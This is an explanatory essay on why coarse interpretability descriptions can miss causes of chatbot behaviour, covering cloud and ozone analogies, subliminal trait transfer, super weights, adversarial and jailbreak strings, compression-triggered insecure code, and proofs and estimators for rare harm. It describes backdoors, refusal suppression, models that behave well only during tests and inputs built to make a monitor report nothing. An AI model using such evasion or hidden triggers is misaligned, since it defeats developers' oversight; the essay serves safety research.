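A description is least useful when the cause of a behaviour lies wholly in the details it discards. The coarse variables are then the same whether or not the behaviour is about to occur, so they can't help a tester find it. Suppose the "deception" pattern appears in every kind of lie that anyone has recorded, but one unusual opening sentence makes the chatbot lie through activations that the description discards. Refitting the pattern or intervening on it would not help, because it plays no part in these lies. The developer would have to examine the fine-scale activations or watch the chatbot's behaviour.

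Climate scientists have made two discoveries of this kind, one with a detailed simulation and the other with an instrument on the ground.

### Clouds that break up at high carbon dioxide

Stratocumulus clouds cover about a fifth of the low-latitude oceans and reflect 30 to 60% of the sunlight that hits them. They persist because their tops lose heat as infrared radiation, the cooled air sinks, and moist air from near the sea rises to replace it. Some of the important mixing happens over tens of metres or less, far too small for a global model to resolve.

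In 2019, Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel published a simulation of the air over a small patch of subtropical ocean, fine enough to represent these motions directly. They connected the patch to a simplified column of tropical air and raised the carbon dioxide from 400 parts per million, a little below today's level. The clouds lost some water at first but still covered the sky. At about 1,200 parts per million they broke up into scattered cumulus. The subtropical sea then warmed by about 10 °C and the tropical sea by about 8 °C, on top of the ordinary greenhouse warming. When the researchers lowered the carbon dioxide again, the cloud sheet did not return until the level fell below 300 parts per million.

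| | 400 ppm | 1,200 ppm | 1,300 ppm, after breakup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared cooling of the cloud tops (watts per square metre) | 74 | 62 | 5 |
| Heat carried up by evaporation (watts per square metre) | 107 | 121 | 209 |

Two changes destabilise the clouds. Extra greenhouse gas above them sends more infrared radiation down, which slows the cooling of their tops and, as Carbon Brief's *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds tipping point* explains, reduces the moisture that reaches them from the surface. The warmer sea also evaporates more water. That water releases heat when it condenses, which strengthens the turbulence that pulls dry air into the cloud from above. An older theory combines the two effects in one number,

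$$S = \frac{\text{evaporation}}{\text{cloud-top cooling}} \times \frac{\text{cloud thickness}}{\text{height of cloud top}}$$

and predicts a breakup when S passes about 0.6. In the simulation S was 0.4 at 400 parts per million and 0.7 at 1,200.

The estimate of 8 °C for the whole planet comes from simple arithmetic. Subtropical stratocumulus covers about 6.5% of the Earth and reduces the sunlight absorbed there by about 110 watts per square metre, compared with 10 for scattered cumulus. If each extra watt per square metre warms the planet by 1.2 °C, the breakup adds

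$$(110 - 10) \times 0.065 \times 1.2 \approx 8\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

The value of 1.2 is typical of the more sensitive global models. With 0.8 instead, the answer would be about 5 °C.

Global models had been run with up to 9,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide without showing any such transition, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed it. In Caltech's *High CO2 Levels Can Destabilize Marine Layer Clouds*, Schneider says the work "points to a blind spot in climate modeling". Fine detail alone had not been enough to find the transition either, because most earlier simulations at this scale prescribed the sea temperature instead of calculating it. That blocked the feedback in which thinner cloud warms the sea and the warmer sea thins the cloud further.

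The threshold is much less certain than the mechanism. Air sinks slowly over the subtropics, and the researchers had to use an approximate formula for this. The sinking should weaken in a warmer climate, which lets the cloud tops rise and makes the clouds more stable. The breakup moved to about 1,400 parts per million when the sinking weakened by 1% per degree of warming, and to about 2,200 when it weakened by 3%. CliMA also notes that the simulation assumes the extra energy spreads evenly around the globe. Real weather varies more than the simulation did, which would probably narrow the gap between the levels at which the clouds break up and re-form.

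Other simulations give partial support. Tan, Schneider and colleagues (2017) had already found in *Large-eddy simulation of subtropical cloud-topped boundary layers* that stratocumulus breaks up in a warm enough climate because its tops cool less, but the two studies are not fully independent, since Schneider and Pressel worked on both. Salazar and Tziperman (2023) cite a separate fine-scale simulation, by Bellon and Geoffroy, that also produced two stable cloud states, although through a different mechanism. Nobody has observed a breakup of this kind, which would require carbon dioxide to nearly triple.

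### The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy some of this ozone. By the early 1980s, models predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades, mainly around 40 km up. These models included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

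In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger loss of ozone. British scientists had measured ozone above Halley, an Antarctic research station, since the 1950s. The October average had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. A NASA satellite had recorded very low values too, but the processing software flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error, and NASA's scientists were still checking those readings when the British paper appeared. The satellite data then showed that the hole covered the whole continent.

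Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the missing chemistry in 1986. Thin clouds form high above Antarctica in the dark of winter, and two chlorine compounds that do not attack ozone react on the cloud particles:

$$\mathrm{HCl} + \mathrm{ClONO_2} \rightarrow \mathrm{Cl_2} + \mathrm{HNO_3}$$

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules into atoms, which destroy ozone. Without a surface to react on, the two compounds react far too slowly to matter. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and measured much more reactive chlorine than the gas reactions could explain, in the same places where ozone was missing.

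Tuning the gas reactions would not have predicted the ozone hole, because the models had no variable for the surfaces on which the chlorine reacted. Farman and colleagues found the hole without a better model because they had a long record of ozone measurements and believed it when it disagreed with expectations. A developer can likewise measure lying directly by having people read random conversations and count the lies. Dismissing a strange answer as a glitch because the description showed nothing unusual would be the equivalent of NASA's flag on low ozone readings.

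### Traits that pass through random numbers

In neural networks, training data provides a clear example of a cause outside the description. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

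No description of what training data means can capture the traits that subliminal learning passes on. Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to look for the trait in the teacher's numbers, and the models could not find it. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, so a company that trains one model on another's output cannot rely on reading that output to keep them out.

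A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and some training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any set of inputs, its outputs change by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student now takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights move by

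$$s = \eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \cdot d = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is a small positive number. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If a step of training that increased the teacher's love of owls produced d, the student's step tends to increase it too. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It requires shared starting weights, because a different network would have a different J. It also covers only one small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas in the owl experiment only the teacher's instructions had changed.

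Later experiments suggest that the link between owls and particular numbers has little to do with meaning. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The noise should have weakened the shift if it depended on something the model had learned, such as an association between cats and the number nine. The result fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, though it doesn't prove that noise is the only channel.

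The numbers can transmit more than simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) biased the teacher by adding a fixed direction to its activations instead of instructing it. Students trained on the resulting data became more likely to produce specific multi-word phrases.

### When subliminal learning occurs

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how fragile the effect is. Much of the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction BA to each weight matrix, where B and A are thin matrices whose shorter dimension is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,192 adjustable numbers.

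*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) traced the weak results at low rank to the step size used in training. With the best step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

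The second student is not necessarily safe. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights can also transfer the trait, but that it takes orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 training. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights strengthened the transfer, although developers might expect them to weaken it.

Behavioural tests can easily miss what the student has learned. Nief and colleagues used data from a teacher with a preference for wolves to train one student to continue number sequences after a default instruction that called it ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves 98% of the time with that instruction, 13% with no instruction, and 0.9% with an instruction that called it Qwen, the model's real name. Anyone who tested it only as Qwen would have concluded that it was somewhat biased against wolves. The wording of the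 question matters too. When asked to name their favourite animal in one word, many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen", yet they kept mentioning the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers.

### Reading the trait from the weights

Some fine-scale checks can find these traits. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that each had a preference for one of 35 things, including animals, colours, art styles and household objects. They then used the change in each student's weights to calculate which words it would make the model more likely to produce. This "weight lens" identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the training data.

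The check works on the difference between two versions of a network, which is much easier to interpret than the finished network because most of what the network has learned is common to both versions and cancels out. OpenAI's researchers also compared a model before and after training in the search that led them to the toxic persona feature.

A similar check can fail, however. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the change in a student's activations and decoded the average into words. When the teacher's preference came from a direction added to its activations, the top words were "Cats" or "Eagles". When it came from written instructions, the top words were mostly unrelated fragments, even though those students had picked up the preference about as well or better. Amjith and colleagues also used instructed teachers, and these did leave readable traces in the weights, so the difference may lie in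 the models, the amount of data or the use of weights instead of activations. A developer can't assume that a check that works on one kind of hidden trait will work on another.

Even a successful check may reveal only the topic of a change and not the model's new attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference. A developer who found "weapons" in a change of weights would still need to test whether the chatbot had become more or less careful about weapons.

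### Single weights that disable a model

Removing a single weight can ruin a language model's output. In November 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues set one of Llama-7B's almost seven billion weights to zero. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its scores on standard tests fell to about the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the critical one, lowered its scores by at most a few percentage points.

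The critical weight is in an early layer, where it produces one huge activation that later layers carry forward almost unchanged. Yu and colleagues found the weight with a single run of the network, by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of the same step. When they removed the weight but restored the huge activation, the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

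A description that summarises weights by their average effect cannot represent an individual weight that the model depends on, and one that keeps the largest weights may still omit it. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, depend on such weights. Removing the largest weights from some other models had no effect, so searching by size alone is unreliable, and some models may have no such weights.

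Small edits can also improve a model's performance. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model's developers had warned that it could reason in circles, and the edit fixed this fault. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

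A developer who edits or briefly retrains a chatbot after testing it therefore cannot assume the old test results still hold just because 99.98% of the weights are the same.

### Adversarial inputs

Tiny changes to an input can have large effects too. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues altered a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 58% confidence. They changed each pixel by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. People could see no difference, but the network classified the altered image as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers call such an input adversarial.

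One explanation is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each one slightly affects the readings of the others. Suppose a network reads the strength of feature 1 as

$$\text{reading}_1 = a_1 + \sum_{i} o_i\, a_i$$

where a_i is the true strength of feature i in the input and o_i is its overlap with feature 1. Let there be 400 other features with overlaps of 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who can change each true strength by at most 0.1 can lower a₁ by 0.1 and choose the direction of every other change so that they all lower the reading. Together the others subtract 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2. If feature 1 really has strength 2, its reading falls below zero, and a monitor that watches it reports nothing. With no overlap, the same attacker could only have reduced the reading to 1.9.

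Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in toy networks in 2022. As the networks began to represent more features than they had dimensions, their vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled. That supports the explanation for small networks, but overlap is probably not the whole cause. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that a network misclassified them, gave each image the wrong label the network had chosen, and trained a new network on these images. The new network classified ordinary images far better than chance. Some of the invisible patterns must therefore be real regularities that networks learn because they help with prediction. A description made of features that people can name will leave these patterns out.

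Language models have the same weakness. In 2023, researchers found strings of apparently meaningless text that made chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. A coarse description sometimes captures the effect of such a string. Arditi and colleagues found that one string suppressed the refusal direction. A developer monitoring that direction might have noticed the suppression, but could not have predicted from the description that this string would cause it.

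### Numerical precision and hardware

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, bfloat16, a common number format for language models, can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when another 1 is added, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests the computer is processing at the same time.

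Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in 2025. They sent a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always select the most likely token. They got 80 different answers, though all 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that other requests could not affect their order, all 1,000 responses were the same.

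These differences are usually harmless, but they can add up over long answers. In the same year, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues found that changing the type of chip, the number of chips or the number of simultaneous requests could shift a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. Rounding errors determine what the chatbot writes when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a description that misses a fifth of the variance in a layer's activations cannot represent errors that small.

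Compression causes larger changes. To save memory, companies often round a network's weights to a few allowed values before releasing it. If those values are 0.25 apart, every weight between 0.375 and 0.625 becomes 0.5, so two networks that behave differently can turn into the same compressed network. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues exploited this to produce models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after standard compression. A description fitted to the full-precision network could therefore be accurate and still not reveal how the compressed network that people download behaves.

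### Where to search

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient inspection can find certain behaviours that someone has planted in a network. Many other behaviours do leave traces, and a developer can look for them in a sensible order:

1. Run the chatbot exactly as users will, with the same number format, chips, default instructions and tools. Let it finish whole conversations and have people count the harmful behaviour directly.
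2. Compare the network with its earlier versions. Read the change in weights as words after every round of training, and find out whether any training data came from a model with the same starting weights.
3. Record the largest individual activations as well as the averages, and remove the weights that produce them one at a time.
4. Search for two inputs that have the same coarse description but lead to different behaviour.
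5. Investigate every conversation in which the description and the behaviour disagree before dismissing it as an error.

The fourth check tests closure directly. If c(u) is the coarse description of input u and X(u) is the behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer, an optimizer can look for the pair u and u′ that maximises

$$|X(u) - X(u')| - \mu\, \lVert c(u) - c(u') \rVert$$

where μ sets how heavily it penalises a difference between the descriptions. If it finds a pair with nearly identical descriptions and very different behaviour, the developer can copy parts of the remainder from one run to the other to locate the missing cause.

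A developer can't test every input, so it helps to start where small causes have large effects. Stratocumulus clouds changed little until they approached their threshold, and the nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a conversation in which it is almost equally likely to comply or refuse. Long tasks are also worth testing because the chatbot's output keeps returning as input, which allows the kind of feedback that earlier cloud simulations had blocked. The developer should also look at inputs that leave an unusually large remainder, or an ordinary-sized one in an unusual direction. These searches won't reliably find a trigger that works far from any threshold, like the ChatGPT instruction in the wolf experiment, so the developer should also spend some effort varying default instructions, formats and languages at random.

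### What a clean result is worth

The developer can estimate a search's success rate by having other people plant known behaviours in copies of the network. If the search finds all 20 of 20 planted behaviours, the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. If it finds 18, the limit is about 72%.

These figures apply only to behaviours like the planted ones. In an earlier example, a clean result from a test that catches 90% of deceptive networks lowered the chance of deception from 10% to about 1.1%. If the test catches 90% of deceptions like the planted ones but can never find the other half of possible deceptions, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 5.8%.

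Success can depend heavily on the kind of check. Maier describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to identify which of two models was a sycophant, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. Given only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts. When it could also see which tokens the models attended to in texts it chose, it identified the sycophant in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The people who plant the behaviours should therefore work separately from those who design the search, and should include kinds of behaviour that the designers have not prepared for.

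## Bounding what the discarded detail can do

A search that finds no problems gives a developer some reason to think the discarded detail is harmless. A bound would show that the detail's effect cannot exceed a stated amount, even in cases nobody has looked at. Scale-aware interpretability aims for this kind of guarantee. Nobody has such a bound for a full-sized chatbot, largely because small errors can grow as they pass through the layers, and a proof must allow for the worst case.

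### The amplification bound

Suppose the chatbot refuses a request when a final score is positive and complies when it is negative. At one layer, a developer replaces the activations a with a description's approximation â. The remainder, a − â, has length at most r, and the later layers can enlarge any difference by at most a factor of L. Then

$$|\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(\hat a)| \le L\,r$$

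If the approximation gives a score of 2, the margin is 2. With r = 0.1 and L = 10, the remainder can change the score by at most 1, whatever it contains, so the full network must also refuse.

The simplest way to find L is to work out the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a difference, called its Lipschitz constant, and multiply these factors together. With a factor of 1.5 per layer and 20 layers, L is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The remainder could then change the score by as much as 330, so a margin of 2 gives no guarantee. The developer would have to shrink r to 0.0006, or apply the description no more than seven layers before the output. If the description also adds a new error of 0.1 after every layer, the score could change by about three times as much.

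The bound grows so fast because it multiplies the remainder by 1.5 at every layer, even though that factor applies only to the direction the layer stretches most. Suppose the odd layers multiply one activation by 1.5 and another by 0.5, and the even layers do the opposite. Each pair of layers multiplies both activations by 0.75, so after 20 layers a remainder of 0.1 has shrunk to about 0.006. Multiplying the separate factors still gives a bound of about 330. Combining the layers before measuring the factor would give the right answer here, but the non-linear steps in a real network make this hard. The input determines which units output zero, so the combined effect of two layers changes from one input to the next.

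Direction also matters when errors add up. Twenty errors of length 0.1 have a combined length of 2 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.45 if their directions are unrelated. Tests on ordinary inputs might well show a combined length close to 0.45. A proof has to allow for 2 unless it rules out the errors lining up, and an attacker will look for inputs that align them.

The value of r also needs a proof, because a remainder that stayed shorter than 0.1 in 50,000 test conversations might be longer in the next one.

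### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works may supply the missing reason. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 small networks, each trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible lists, so the researchers could also run each network on all of them, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

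The networks are transformers with a single attention layer, which gives each number in the list a weight and combines the numbers in proportion to their weights. The researchers found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. The largest number therefore dominates the combination, and the network copies it to the output.

This explanation makes a much shorter proof possible. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that answers correctly when the smaller numbers are all the same will also answer correctly for mixtures of them. So the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the weights depend almost entirely on the size of each number. The proof assumes worst-case values for anything the explanation leaves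 out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one minor component, with a careful error bound | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same approximation, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

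The minor component in the last two rows carries the final number in the list directly to the output. It hardly affects the answers, but a crude bound on it makes the proof worthless. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

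The savings in computation would be much larger for longer lists. Going from four numbers to 20 multiplies the number of possible lists by about 10²⁹, but multiplies the computation needed for the second proof in the table by only about 25, though the accuracy it could prove might be lower. Even with four numbers, a bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 lists on which the network might fail, far too many to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

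Small errors were a problem even though the networks had only one layer. The attention weights depend on a product of several matrices. Replacing that product with a simple approximation caused little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, understanding a network's main algorithm won't be enough to prove that it works.

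### Proofs for language models

People wrote those proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a single set of features for many layers. If layer l can enlarge a difference by at most K_l, the error obeys

$$\text{error}_l \le K_l \times \text{error}_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l$$

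This is the same amplification bound, with a new error at each step. For TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the bound is useful within a single layer but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit, and a non-linear step prevents the proof from treating them separately. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still copied the activations almost as accurately. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Researchers may therefore be able to train descriptions to be easier to use in proofs, although the penalty hasn't yet produced a useful bound for a whole model.

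Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the size of the remainder, which is the other number in the amplification bound. They replaced words in sentences with synonyms and defined a region around the resulting activations at each layer. They then used a verifier, a program that calculates limits that hold for every point in a region, to prove a limit on how far an SAE's approximation could be from the true activations in that region. In an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved that no single activation could be off by more than 1. Because GPT-2 has 768 activations per token, the whole remainder could still have a length of about 28.

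The proven limits were higher in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the increase was not just due to a weakness in the verifier. When Ladner and Althoff retrained a layer-6 SAE to keep the proven limit small, the limit fell by about 90%. But the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest after rewording. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

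Proving something about the whole network would require chaining the layers together, so that every possible output of one layer falls inside the region already checked for the next. At layer 6, the checked region was about five times too small. Even a chained proof would cover only inputs near the chosen sentences. It would show that the description was accurate but not that the network was safe, because an accurate SAE can still lack a feature for the dangerous behaviour.

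Another method certifies statements about attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finding from one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and proves that it holds throughout a limited region around that input. A developer could use this to check that an explanation holds for more than the single input it came from.

### Estimating without samples

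Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid compounding errors by targeting typical behaviour instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has built its research programme around this idea. It aims to calculate from the weights how often a network will do something harmful, without relying on test runs.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan as of June 2026. Researchers would watch a network during training and record any structure that training adds to the weights. An estimator would use this record and a description of the inputs the network will receive to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if no one had observed one. Further training would then reduce that probability.

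The programme relies on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states it for a network M with weights θ that takes an input in two parts, a context c and a remaining part x. Given a short explanation π of the network, an estimator G should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

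in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Random sampling achieves the same accuracy in the same time. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has the time of 10,000 runs, and its average squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance of the output. The context is there to prevent a trick. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0 elsewhere. Sampling would estimate an overall average of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 1s only for those 100 inputs and assumes an average of 0 for the rest. This protects against a network that behaves well only during tests, because good behaviour in tests doesn't count as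 evidence about other inputs. Winer acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no precise definition yet.

The explanation may be as long as the list of weights and impossible for a person to understand, which makes it very different from the coarse descriptions that most interpretability researchers produce. The estimator still leaves out a great deal, but it assumes that whatever the explanation omits behaves like random noise.

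### Pieces that cannot conspire

The bound then depends on whether the omitted parts are independent. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows they are independent can estimate that probability from about 3 million samples, whereas finding one case by chance would take around 10¹⁸. But if the same trigger phrase makes all three conditions true, the probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

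For this reason, Winer wants an analysis to break a network into simple pieces that cannot "conspire", meaning that they cannot combine to produce a bad outcome. A single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone, but checking neurons one at a time would not rule out deception, because deception arises from how they act together. In practice, Winer looks for ways to write an estimate as a sum of terms with no known correlation between them.

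A worst-case proof assumes that the unexplained errors all reinforce one another, while a mechanistic estimate assumes that they don't unless the explanation gives a reason. The second assumption produces far more useful numbers, but it makes an incomplete explanation dangerous, because if training has linked the three conditions and the explanation omits the link, the estimate will be much too low. Training a network to lower the estimate could make this worse by favouring links that the explanation omits. Winer therefore says the estimator has to withstand a network trained against it.

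Finding complete explanations may be very hard. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that researchers don't know how to divide a limited budget for explanation among everything in a network that might need explaining. According to a later reply, the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to require dividing a budget this way. Even very small networks are still hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights that researchers have yet to explain.

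*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that matching the accuracy of random sampling is also a weak standard for very rare events. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million. Estimating it from 10,000 random samples gives an average squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹², which is 100 times smaller, although the guess contains no information about the network. An estimator used to support a claim about rare harm therefore has to be accurate relative to the probability itself. The Alignment Research Center expects estimators that can match sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

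### Wide random networks

The programme's clearest success concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a simple non-linear function. It estimates their average output when each input number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

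For one unit, there is an exact formula. Suppose a unit multiplies two such inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. The total follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so the average output is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99$$

Sampling would need about 21,000 runs to get within a typical error of 1%.

Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The method therefore tracks cumulants, statistics that begin with the means and covariances and continue with measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. In a network n units wide, tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

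Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough target errors, the best version of their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes that the non-linear steps are polynomials. In experiments with a more common non-linear step and networks 256 units wide, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Depth is therefore a problem for average-case estimates as well as worst-case bounds.

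The method did particularly well on rare events. The researchers changed the last step so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. For events with a probability near two in a million, the method's typical error was under 30% when it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

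The main difficulty doesn't arise with random weights, because nothing has coordinated them. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists extending the estimates to trained networks as the next goal. In 2025 the center reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights. It has also solved other random problems, such as estimating the share of possible answers that satisfy a random set of logical conditions, and has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random MLPs.

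### Rare outputs of trained transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested less ambitious methods for estimating rare behaviour in small trained language models with one, two and four transformer layers. Wu and Hilton defined eight kinds of random input, including strings of Spanish tokens and fragments of Python code, and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities from about 4 billion runs, then tested how well each method could estimate them with a budget of 65,536 runs.

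The most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output. It corrects for this by counting each success as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) is its probability in the altered sample.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when two particular tokens appear, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The true rate is one in a million. If a researcher raises each token's probability to one half, a quarter of the samples trigger the harmful answer. The researcher then weights each harmful answer by (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million, so the average is again one in a million. A hundred samples are enough for a typical error of about 17%. But the researcher has to know which tokens to favour. If a second pair has the same effect but rarely appears in the altered sample, the estimate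 will probably be too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

Wu and Hilton's second approach estimates the probability of a rare output without needing to find a harmful input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The approach worked better than ordinary sampling but not as well as importance sampling.

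The second approach could still help where searching for an input is impractical. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. No one can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. However, a tiny probability doesn't make a chatbot safe if somebody has planted a trigger in it and can use it at will.

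An average can rule out such a trigger only if the average is extremely small. Suppose a distribution gives every possible text a probability of at least q. If the chance of harm under that distribution is below q, no text can cause harm. Wu and Hilton suggest a similar use of wide distributions to detect a model that misbehaves only after release. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, q is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷ for texts of ten tokens and 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰ for texts of 1,000.

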